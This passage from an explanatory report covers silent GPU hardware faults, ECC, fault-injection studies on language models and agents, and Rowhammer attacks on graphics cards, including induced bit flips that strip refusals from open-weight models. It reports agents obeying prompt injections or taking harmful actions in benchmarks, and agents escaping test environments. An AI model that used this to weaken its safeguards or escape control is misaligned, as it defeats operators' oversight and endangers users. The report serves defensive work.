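A transient fault happens once on healthy hardware. For example, a high-energy particle might flip a bit, after which the chip works normally. A permanent fault comes from lasting damage or a manufacturing defect. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because a damaged circuit fails only with certain inputs or under certain conditions.

A memory fault changes a stored number, such as a weight, while a computation fault produces a wrong result from correct inputs. Even a one-time computation fault can leave wrong numbers in a request's key-value cache.

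Permanent damage often causes intermittent errors. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. They traced every silent error they confirmed to a GPU with lasting damage, yet none of the errors occurred every time. When they trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one damaged GPU, only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

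Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. When they replayed the workload that had exposed each fault, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while about 40% appeared around a year after deployment. A GPU can therefore work correctly during a safety test and start making errors months later.

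Faults can also occur during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected such errors into training and found that they can act like harmless noise, but can also cause sudden jumps in the loss or stop a model from improving. Any such damage ends up in the weights, so a safety test of the finished model would include its effects.

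### How memory repairs wrong bits

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits so that valid patterns differ in several places. The smallest number of differing bits between any two valid patterns is the code's distance. A simple code with a distance of 4 stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The hardware looks for the valid pattern nearest to a damaged one.

| Wrong bits in a stored 0000 | Example | Nearest valid pattern | Result |
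|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | Correct repair |
| 2 | 0011 | 0000 and 1111 are equally near | Error detected, no repair |
| 3 | 0111 | 1111 | "Repair" to the wrong value |

GPU memory achieves the same distance with a much smaller share of check bits, typically 16 for every 256 bits of data. This code still detects some three-bit errors. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) explain that the check has 65,536 possible results. One result means no error, and 272 results each point to a single bit to repair. Nearly all the rest indicate an error that the code cannot repair. If a larger error produced every result equally often, it would go undetected in 273 of 65,536 cases, or 0.4%. Ko and colleagues give a matching detection rate of about 99.6% for errors of more than two bits.

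According to NVIDIA, when its recent GPUs detect an error they cannot repair, they can contain it, take the affected part of memory out of use and replace a faulty row with a spare. Containing an error usually means stopping the program that was using the bad data.

These recovery features do not always work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and found that the features limited the effect of two-bit errors 70.6% of the time. In one case, an uncontained memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted staff to reset the GPU.

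ECC protects stored numbers but does not check the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no link between a GPU's ECC error count and its silent errors, and they ruled out memory as the source of the errors they studied. Lei and colleagues did find one memory fault, in which a single bit of a stored intermediate value changed. ECC should have repaired it but was not triggered.

### How often faults occur

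Detected and silent errors affect safety differently. A detected error usually stops the job, so a user sees a failure or delay, whereas after a silent error the model continues with a wrong number.

The best available counts come from large training runs. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days, and Ko and colleagues note that memory errors beyond repair interrupted the job 72 times. Scaled to 1,000 GPUs and a year, this is

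72 / (16,384 × 54) × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 30

Lei and colleagues found 18 silent incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. With 8,760 hours in a year, the rate is

18 / 35,000,000 × 8,760 × 1,000 ≈ 4.5

A second estimate of the rate of silent errors is similar. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, with roughly 1.4% of failures due to silent errors. That is about 2.8 silent errors per 1,000 GPUs per year.

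| Type of error | Where | Events per 1,000 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Detected memory error that interrupted the job | Meta | About 30 |
| Silent error, found by continuous checks | ByteDance | About 4.5 |
| Silent error, identified after a failure | Meta | About 2.8 |

The silent error rates are minimums because they count only detected errors. To save time, the ByteDance system checked only a sample of matrix multiplications. Only 3 of its 18 recorded incidents caused a visible training failure. The rate also depends on maintenance. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many faulty GPUs.

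Newer and older GPUs are hard to compare from these figures because studies count different events. Cui and colleagues found that on Delta, errors in GPU hardware other than memory were more than 30 times as frequent as memory errors. Many of the non-memory errors made the GPU unusable but did not produce a wrong answer.

At the ByteDance rate, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would have four or five silent incidents a year, and one with 100,000 would have about 450. An incident can be anything from one wrong number to a GPU that makes errors for weeks. These rates come from training, where a jump in the loss can reveal a fault. A service that only answers users has no loss to monitor, so a defective GPU might stay in use longer.

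At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Clock speeds, temperatures and status registers all looked normal. Some faults affected only certain number formats. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in detail on four defective GPUs, and all four gave wrong results in FP32 or FP64 but correct ones in BF16 and FP16. However, Lei and colleagues found another GPU whose matrix unit made errors in BF16.

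### Why the position of the bit matters

A flipped bit can change a number slightly or enormously, as the earlier example of 0.5 in BF16 showed. BF16 stores 0.5 as 1.0 × 2⁻¹, with an exponent field of 126 (01111110 in binary). The table shows how flipping one bit changes 0.5.

| Bit that flips | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | About 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
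| Sign bit | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For the highest bit, p is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every BF16 number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous.

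In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced part of the damage to the normalization steps, which rescale a whole vector using its mean and standard deviation. A single huge entry distorts both statistics, which in turn distorts every other entry in the vector.

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B and measured how flips at each bit position affected its accuracy on four-way multiple-choice science questions. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had little effect until about one such bit in 100,000 was wrong. With flips in the highest exponent bit, accuracy in some runs fell to near chance at an error rate of one in a trillion.

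These results also show that most flips are harmless even in the worst position, the highest exponent bit. At one error rate, runs averaged about 1.5 flips in that bit, and 10 of 100 runs collapsed. At a tenth of that rate, 1 of 100 collapsed. Both results imply that roughly 1 in 15 of these flips ruined the model's accuracy.

Number formats with fewer exponent bits limit how much a bit flip can change a value. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that models recovered best from bit flips when they used quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Quantization can therefore make a model more resistant to random bit flips, even when rounding weakens its refusals.

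Much of this research began with image classifiers. Early studies examined how an error's spread depends on the number format, bit position and layer, and a 2019 study by Hong and colleagues showed that hardware errors could severely damage a classifier's accuracy. Ko and colleagues included an image classifier, ResNet-50, for comparison, and it kept its accuracy with one wrong bit in a billion. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing at that error rate. But Llama-3.1-8B has hundreds of times as many weights, and therefore many more flips at the same rate, so the comparison does not show that a single flip is more dangerous in a language model.

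### What random faults do to a model's output

In fault injection, researchers introduce errors on purpose, usually in software, to measure their effects. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in individual GPU instructions while running six small models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. Each model went through 4,000 runs, with one to eight faults per run. On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault and 85.6% of runs with eight faults were abnormal.

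This rise is about what independent faults would produce. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, then the chance with eight faults is

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

The faults therefore do not seem to have made each other much worse.

Most abnormal runs did not produce wrong answers. Chai and colleagues counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any token differed from the normal output. In a separate experiment, they ran each model 3,000 times with one fault per run and found 200 silent errors. If that is the total for all six models, 1.1% of the faults silently changed the text. Numerical errors caused 89% of them, and wrong memory addresses caused the rest.

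Chai and colleagues also found that flipping the highest exponent bit in 32-bit registers gave a silently wrong output in up to 24.2% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. In one example, the flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The output layer, which produces the logits, was the most vulnerable of the four components they compared. No later layer can dampen an error there before the model chooses a token.

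Huang and colleagues examined when a fault does the most harm. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per run while the model was reading the prompt, while it was producing the first token, or at a random later token. The table gives average accuracy for two of the tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (writing short programs), with fault-free accuracy in the headings.

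| Stage of the fault | BoolQ (83.7%), computation fault | BoolQ, memory fault | HumanEval (42.4%), computation fault | HumanEval, memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| First token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| A later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

In BoolQ, the first token contains the answer, so later faults have no effect. Memory faults did more harm in HumanEval because a program takes many tokens to write, and a wrong weight can disturb all of them. Refusals resemble BoolQ in that the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses. But later tokens can also matter, as in HumanEval, because some models recover from a compliant opening, and a persistent memory fault could interfere with that recovery too.

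These losses are averages over runs that all contained a fault. On a real server, hardly any requests encounter a fault, and a random computation fault is more likely to occur while the model generates the hundreds of later tokens than while it generates the first. The chance that a transient fault flips a given refusal is therefore far smaller than the table might suggest.

Huang and colleagues also found that a mixture-of-experts model withstood memory faults better than a similar dense model, because many of the corrupted weights belonged to experts the model did not use. The router, which selects the experts, was much more sensitive, but it contained less than 0.1% of the weights.

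### Testing agents with damaged weights

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a damaged model keeps acting on its own output. They did 6,814 runs across 218 tasks, with more than 2,400 normal runs and more than 4,300 faulty ones. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The damage lasted the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

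The experiments used three models of similar size, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, and three sets of tasks. HomeBench asks an agent to control smart-home devices. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a message. Agentic Misalignment gives an agent working on its own an opportunity to take a harmful action.

Rubey and colleagues chose two-bit faults because ECC can repair only one wrong bit. But standard GPU memory would normally detect a two-bit error and stop the program, so the experiment better represents hardware without working ECC, or errors that ECC misses, than a typical two-bit error in a data center.

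Many of the failures were obvious. In some runs, the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit, which the researchers call a token storm. This happened in 11.3% of the faulty AgentDojo runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8% with Granite and 1.3% with Qwen3.8, and no agent recovered from it. In HomeBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and the average output grew by 51.3%, mostly because of token storms.

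Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls by noticing that an action had not taken effect, or by checking the call against the tool's required format, and trying again. With the two Qwen models, about a quarter of the runs with such an error still completed the user's task. Rubey and colleagues do not report how often malformed calls occurred without hardware faults, so some of these errors may have had another cause. Qwen3.8 made malformed calls especially often, yet it completed 57.0% of tasks with faults, compared with 51.0% without them.

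After a few faults, the agent still wrote fluently and its actions were correctly formatted, but the actions were wrong. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third reported a problem to the wrong person. A monitor that checks only for garbled text or failed commands would miss these errors.

The table shows the safety results. In AgentDojo, attack success means the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. For Agentic Misalignment, Rubey and colleagues recorded harmful actions directly and had a classifier judge the agent's behavior.

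| Measure | Model | Without a fault | With a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, attack success | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Prompt injection, attack success | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Prompt injection, attack success | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Harmful action | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Harmful action | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |
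| Harmful, judged by classifier | Qwen3.6-27B | 38.9% | 46.7% |
| Harmful, judged by classifier | Qwen3.8-27B | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmful, judged by classifier | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Random faults changed the average success of prompt injection by at most 1.6 points. Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault. This prevents a broken agent from looking safe merely because it could do nothing, but it also excludes any case in which a fault made the agent abandon the user's task and obey the attacker.

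The rise in harmful actions by Qwen3.6 could be due to chance. The study does not report how many runs each percentage represents, but the figures fit about 54 normal runs and 90 faulty ones. In that case, the agent acted harmfully in 18 normal runs and 38 faulty ones. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference would range from a decrease of about 7 percentage points to an increase of about 25. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the runs came from only a few scenarios.

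The apparent improvements in the other two models are even weaker. On the same assumption, Qwen3.8 took a harmful action in three normal runs and three faulty ones, and the percentage was lower for faulty runs only because there were more of them. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

### A rare fault that an average can hide

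Rubey and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6 on all the AgentDojo tasks with one fault that had led to a successful prompt injection. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% on tasks based on the workplace chat program Slack. The agent completed 58.0% of user tasks, compared with 56.0% without the fault, so a check of its usefulness would not have revealed the damage.

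The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result can't show how common such faults are. The result is still informative because success on one task did not guarantee success on the others. If there were 100 tasks, as the round percentages suggest, the fault added 12 successful attacks overall, and some of these could reflect ordinary variation. The increase on the Slack tasks is harder to explain that way, although it was the most striking result among several groups. Repeating the test with this fault, with randomly chosen faults and with no fault would give a firmer answer.

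The average result is compatible with the result from the replayed fault. If 1 fault in 100 raised attack success by 12 points and the other 99 had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.12 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

The study used a new random fault in each faulty run, which made dangerous faults especially hard to find. If an agent obeyed an attacker, the researchers could not tell from that run alone whether the fault was the cause or the agent would have obeyed anyway. They would need to test each fault on many tasks. They would also need to test many faults. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, they would need about 3,000 random faults to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous fault.

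A weight fault of this kind would matter more than a transient error in one calculation, because it would expose every user of that copy of the model until the software reloaded the weights. The field data provide no direct estimate of how often this happens, because they cover silent incidents of all kinds, most of them from faulty arithmetic. No study has measured what share of real faults makes a model less safe. Tests with random faults are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would not have to wait for a rare fault.

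### Range checks

The worst errors make a number far too large, so one protection is to check whether each value is in a plausible range. Ranger, an earlier method for neural networks, limits activations to the range they occupy in normal use. RangeGuard, proposed by Ko and colleagues, builds a similar check into memory. It uses the 16 check bits to protect a short label for each value's range instead of the value's exact bits.

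A simple version uses four labels, for magnitudes below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and above 8. If 0.5 turns into 1.7 × 10³⁸, its label no longer matches the check bits. The hardware recovers the original label and substitutes a typical value for that range, here 0.5. A weight of 0.02 would also come back as 0.5, so the repair can be inaccurate, but the error stays small enough for the rest of the model to tolerate.

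When wrong bits occurred in realistic clusters, Llama-3.2-1B without protection began to lose accuracy at an error rate of around one in 10 billion. With RangeGuard, it remained accurate up to about one in a million. The check reduced speed by only 0.008% in a simulation of an older GPU. RangeGuard deliberately ignores changes within a range, and Ko and colleagues measured accuracy rather than refusals, so its effect on safety behavior is still untested.

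### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Range checks on memory do not detect a wrong calculation that gives a plausible number. Algorithm-based fault tolerance does this by computing a sum in two ways. For matrices A and B, and a column of ones written as **1**,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first, which takes much less work than repeating the full multiplication. For example:

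| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A | rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) |
| B | rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) |
| AB | rows (19, 22) and (43, 50) |
| Row sums of AB | 41 and 93 |
| Row sums of B | 11 and 15 |
| A multiplied by those sums | 41 and 93 |

If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of AB would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch would reveal the error. If a bit in B flips before the check begins, the check misses the error because both sides use the same wrong weight and still agree. To detect that, the software must store the row sums of B while the weights are known to be correct.

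Rounding complicates the check, because the two sums can differ slightly even on healthy hardware. Lei and colleagues therefore added up the results in FP32, before the chip rounded them to BF16. Checks on the rounded values reached a similar detection rate only when errors were about 10,000 times as large. Their system also repeated suspicious calculations and compared the results bit by bit. It identified all eight faulty machines in a test, while the manufacturer's diagnostics identified two. In normal use, it slowed training by 0.86%.

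Checking every computation may be unnecessary, since many errors have little effect on a model's output. ReaLM, a system by Xie and colleagues, corrects errors only when their number and size seem likely to affect the output. In simulations of a chip running at reduced voltage, it cut the increase in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29, with 1.42% more circuit area and 1.79% more power. Huang and colleagues checked only the most sensitive matrix multiplications, about 31% of the matrix computation, and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss.

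Huang and colleagues also tested a check that is relevant to refusals because it covers the start of the response. The software computes the first token twice and starts again if the two results differ. This caught 82.2% of the injected computation faults that had reduced accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. The check can miss a fault that has already corrupted the stored prompt data, because both attempts use the same data. It also works best with greedy decoding and reproducible arithmetic, since otherwise two fault-free calculations can produce different tokens.

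## Can someone cause such faults on purpose?

Yes, this is possible on some hardware. Researchers first flipped bits deliberately in a graphics card's memory in 2025, and by August 2026 they could do it often enough to overwhelm ECC on some workstation cards. An attacker has to run a program on the card itself. Nobody has publicly shown such flips in HBM, the stacked memory in most large AI server chips.

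### The physical effect

DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and graphics cards, stores each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. Every access to one row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. The chip regularly refreshes the charges, but enough accesses between two refreshes can change a neighbouring bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known since 2014. An attacker's program can use it to corrupt data that it has no permission to read or write, because it only needs to access a nearby row.

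### From image models to full takeover

For about a decade, Rowhammer research dealt with the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. They used these flips to cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from 80% to 0.1%. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, a single flipped bit could cause a massive loss of accuracy. Damage this severe is easy to notice because the model stops being useful.

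NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC, which stopped the attack. The researchers warned at the time that an attack causing more bit flips might defeat ECC.

Three more attacks followed at the start of April 2026, targeting the whole computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes the first two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which came from separate teams. Both used bit flips on the graphics card to gain control of the host computer's main memory. They worked only when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, which came a day later and worked with the IOMMU on. It also exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, and took over the test computer in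 under 20 seconds.

GPUThor, published in August 2026 by four researchers at the University of Toronto, was the first of these attacks to defeat ECC.

| Attack | Published | What it showed | With ECC on | With IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | Ruined the accuracy of image models | Stopped | Not relevant, as it stayed on the card |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | Control of the host computer | Stopped | Takeover blocked |
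| GeForge | April 2026 | Control of the host computer | Stopped | Takeover blocked |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | Control of the host computer | Stopped | Worked |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | Repeated crashes and control of the host computer | Worked | NVIDIA says that isolation can block or limit the takeover |

The number of flips rose sharply in a year. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives 16 flips per gigabyte for GPUHammer, 758 for GDDRHammer and between 72,000 and 377,552 for GPUThor, all without ECC. ECC would have repaired most of these flips because they were isolated. But there were so many that two or three sometimes fell within the same protected block, where ECC can repair only one.

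With ECC on, the researchers attacked one section of an A6000's memory for a day. They recorded 11 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it handled incorrectly without reporting a problem. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it.

Press accounts disagree about what the GPUThor attack achieved. Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky in *GPUThor*, calls the attack partially effective and says the researchers did not show that they could run code of their choice. The Hacker News and CyberInsider (2026) both report that the researchers gained full administrator rights with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this worked on all four cards, while The Hacker News mentions only the A6000. Most of the accounts are consistent with bit flips on four cards and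 a takeover on at least one.

### Which memory is affected?

All the published flips in graphics cards were in GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation and consumer cards.

| Memory | Examples of cards tested | Flips found? |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and the consumer RTX 3060 | Yes |
| GDDR6X | RTX 3080 | No |
| GDDR7 | Newer consumer cards | No |
| HBM, including HBM2e | A100 | No |

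GDDR6 cards vary in how vulnerable they are. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers tested 25 of these cards and found bit flips in most of them.

The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones, because a type of memory that withstands today's attacks may not withstand a better one. NVIDIA says that GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested, but the researchers had designed those patterns around GDDR6 cards. On the A6000, the first attack caused 16 flips per gigabyte, and GPUThor later caused at least 72,000 on the same hardware.

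The A100, an older server chip still in wide use, is the main open case. The Next Web, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that, according to the GPUThor paper, the takeover could still work on an A100 because its ECC is of the same class. An attacker would need to cause several flips close together in the A100's HBM, where the researchers found no flips at all. The error correction may therefore have a weakness with no known way to exploit it. As of September 2026, NVIDIA had not said whether the A100 was vulnerable.

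### What an attack on refusals requires

Researchers have shown that a few induced bit flips can remove refusals from open-weight models while barely affecting their other abilities. An operator who tested only the model's general quality might not notice the change, just as quality scores did not reveal the problems with many of the quantized models in Kadadekar's audit.

The attack depended on the operator running the model with ECC off, on a GPU shared with an untrusted tenant (another customer whose programs run on the same card). The attacker also needed to know the weights or have a closely related model to study. Without either, an attacker would do little better than flipping bits at random, and the experiments with AI agents showed that most random flips do nothing useful to an attacker.

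A frontier company's own servers normally meet none of these conditions. Customers can send prompts, which the model processes as data, but cannot run their own programs on the chips. The weights are secret, and the chips mostly use HBM. An attack is more likely to come through an insider, a compromised software package or an AI agent that runs code it has written. The Next Web points out that agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 without needing any hardware flaw. The risk from Rowhammer depends on whether a company lets agents run code on the same chips that serve its users, which is hard to tell from outside.

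Shared rented GPUs are much more exposed. Some cloud services let several customers take turns on one card, and the University of Toronto researchers considered the operators of such systems most at risk. A small company that runs a popular open-weight model on a shared GDDR6 card with ECC off would meet every condition. Fine-tuning the model first might not help much, since it would still closely resemble the published original. Renting a whole card removes the risk from other customers, but not from untrusted software that the company installs itself.

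Someone who runs a model on their own machine has no reason to use Rowhammer against it, because they can fine-tune the refusals away or download a version without them. The danger to the owner comes from other people's software. Saileshwar, who led the Toronto work, says in University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that a downloaded game or AI model could be the entry point for an attack.

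### Would an attacker bother with refusals?

An attacker who can induce bit flips usually has more useful options. The GPUBreach team stole cryptographic keys from GPU memory, and CyberInsider reports that the same access could leak a language model's weights and other customers' data. An intruder with administrator rights could also replace the model or change its instructions, which is simpler and more reliable than altering individual bits. Someone who only wants harmful answers can run an open-weight model on their own computer.

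Removing refusals by Rowhammer therefore makes most sense as sabotage, where the attacker wants someone else's service to misbehave without an obvious break-in. The attack changes bits in memory but leaves the files on disk unchanged, so an operator who inspected those files would find nothing wrong. Sabotage seems a narrow motive compared with theft or extortion. The difference matters little in practice to an operator, though, because the first steps in defending against all these attacks are the same.

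### Keeping untrusted programs off the card

Separating tenants is the most direct defense, because every published attack starts with a program running on the target GPU. GPUThor advises operators not to share a physical card between customers who don't trust each other. This defense works even if a later attack succeeds on HBM or defeats stronger error correction.

Separation costs more because a card that several customers could have shared now serves only one. According to The Next Web, short-term GPU capacity already costs about twice as much as long-term capacity. Separation also can't protect a customer from malicious code in its own software, so operators need to restrict what runs on a dedicated card too.

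It can be hard to judge exposure across many machines. OSG, which coordinates shared computing for researchers in the United States, has had NVIDIA A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards in its pool. Both use GDDR6 memory, but NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable. OSG (2026) told its members to list their cards and memory types, and to deal first with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines on which users can run any GPU program.

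### What ECC still does

ECC is still useful despite GPUThor. It repairs single flips, and most of the remaining errors stop the card. Resetting the card clears its memory, so the software has to reload the weights, which removes any earlier changes to them. With ECC off, an attacker can keep changing bits without raising any alarm.

The one-day test gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Eleven of the 12 errors that ECC could not repair were detected. If each such error had a 1 in 12 chance of going unnoticed, the chance that three in a row would do so is

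(1/12)³ = 1/1,728

An attack on refusals that needed several changes would probably crash the card many times before it succeeded, and the silent errors would also have to fall on useful weights. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single silent error. It also doesn't apply to a takeover of the computer, which may need only one successful corruption. CyberInsider reports that the card does not stop instantly when it detects an error, so a program can briefly use the wrong data.

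The Toronto team found that ECC slowed machine learning tasks by up to 10%. ECC also takes up some of the card's memory, and some consumer cards don't offer it. In its 2025 guidance, NVIDIA asked owners of workstation and data center cards from seven product families to make sure that system-level ECC was on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Hopper and Blackwell cards that have a second form of ECC built into the memory chips use that form automatically.

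### Watching for errors

An attack on a card with ECC produces far more errors than normal wear does. At the rate in Meta's training run, a GPU would have a job-stopping memory error about once every 33 years. GPUThor caused one about every two hours, more than 100,000 times as often. The chips and memory types differ, but the gap is so large that an attack is unlikely to be mistaken for wear. Errors that ECC repairs should increase even sooner, and the researchers recommend treating a sudden increase in them as an attack in progress.

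NVIDIA also advises operators to watch for unexpected resets and for the card replacing damaged memory rows with spares. Under sustained attack, a card can run out of spare rows and report that it needs replacing. An operator who mistakes this for ordinary wear might install a new card and leave the attacker's program running on it.

Monitoring counters do not record silent errors, and they are useful only if somebody acts on them. On the Delta supercomputer, nobody acted on a counter for 17 days.

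### Isolating the host computer

The IOMMU protects the rest of the computer from a compromised graphics card. According to OSG's summary of NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover that GPUThor demonstrated. Many computers come with it switched off to avoid compatibility problems, so administrators have to check that it is on.

The IOMMU does not protect the card's own memory, where the model's weights are, so it has no effect on an attack that only alters weights. GPUBreach also got around the IOMMU through flaws in the driver, so the IOMMU's protection depends on the driver having no such flaws. NVIDIA therefore recommends using the IOMMU together with ECC, and warns that updating the driver does not fully solve a hardware problem.

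### Checking and reloading the weights

Weights should stay the same while a model is serving users, so an operator can check them directly. The software computes a fingerprint of the weights from a trusted copy, then periodically computes another from the card's memory and compares the two.

An attacker can change a model's weights without changing their sum, so a simple sum can't reliably detect tampering. If the weights 3, 5 and 8 become 4, 4 and 8, the total is still 16. A cryptographic hash would reveal the change, because it is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.

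A card that reads 700 gigabytes per second could read the 35-gigabyte INT4 version of Llama-3.1-70B in a twentieth of a second, though computing the hash would add time. With hourly checks, a change made at a random moment would last half an hour on average before the operator found it. Reloading the weights every hour would limit the damage in the same way without identifying the cause, but an attacker who still had access could attack again.

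These checks miss changes outside the weights. In one demonstration, GPUBreach altered a widely used NVIDIA mathematics library instead of the model. The accuracy of image models fell from as much as 80% to about zero, with almost no effect on response time. A hash of the weights would still have matched, so the operator would have to check the program code as well. An intruder with administrator rights could also falsify the result, unless the check runs on a separate machine that the intruder does not control.

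### Stronger memory

The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. They recommend error correction that can repair several wrong bits at once, and two defenses from the newer DDR5 standard for main memory. Per-Row Activation Counting counts how often programs access each row, so the chip can refresh the neighbours before their charge changes. Refresh Management gives the chip extra time for these refreshes.

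Operators can't add these features to cards they already own. Newer memory is not automatically safe either, since Rowhammer attacks have succeeded against some DDR5 memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can repair some damaged memory, but according to The Next Web, the GPUThor paper says this slows the attack without stopping it.

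## Do users get the model that was tested?

Users do not always get the model that was tested. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems worsened some of Claude's answers for about a month. A year earlier, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's own weights. Much less is known about whether such differences change how often a model refuses requests.

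A service can differ from the tested model in its outputs, quality or safety. Its outputs differ if it produces different text, or the same texts with different frequencies. Its quality differs if it does better or worse at its tasks, and its safety differs if it refuses a different share of harmful requests. A service can reword every answer without getting worse, and Kadadekar's audit found quantized models that refused fewer harmful requests while their quality scores held up.

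### Three faults at Anthropic

The American company Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
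| Improbable tokens in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not stated |
| Improbable tokens in answers | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not stated |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 (Haiku) and September 12 (Opus 3) | Not stated |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. It was rare until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004%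 on Google's Vertex AI.

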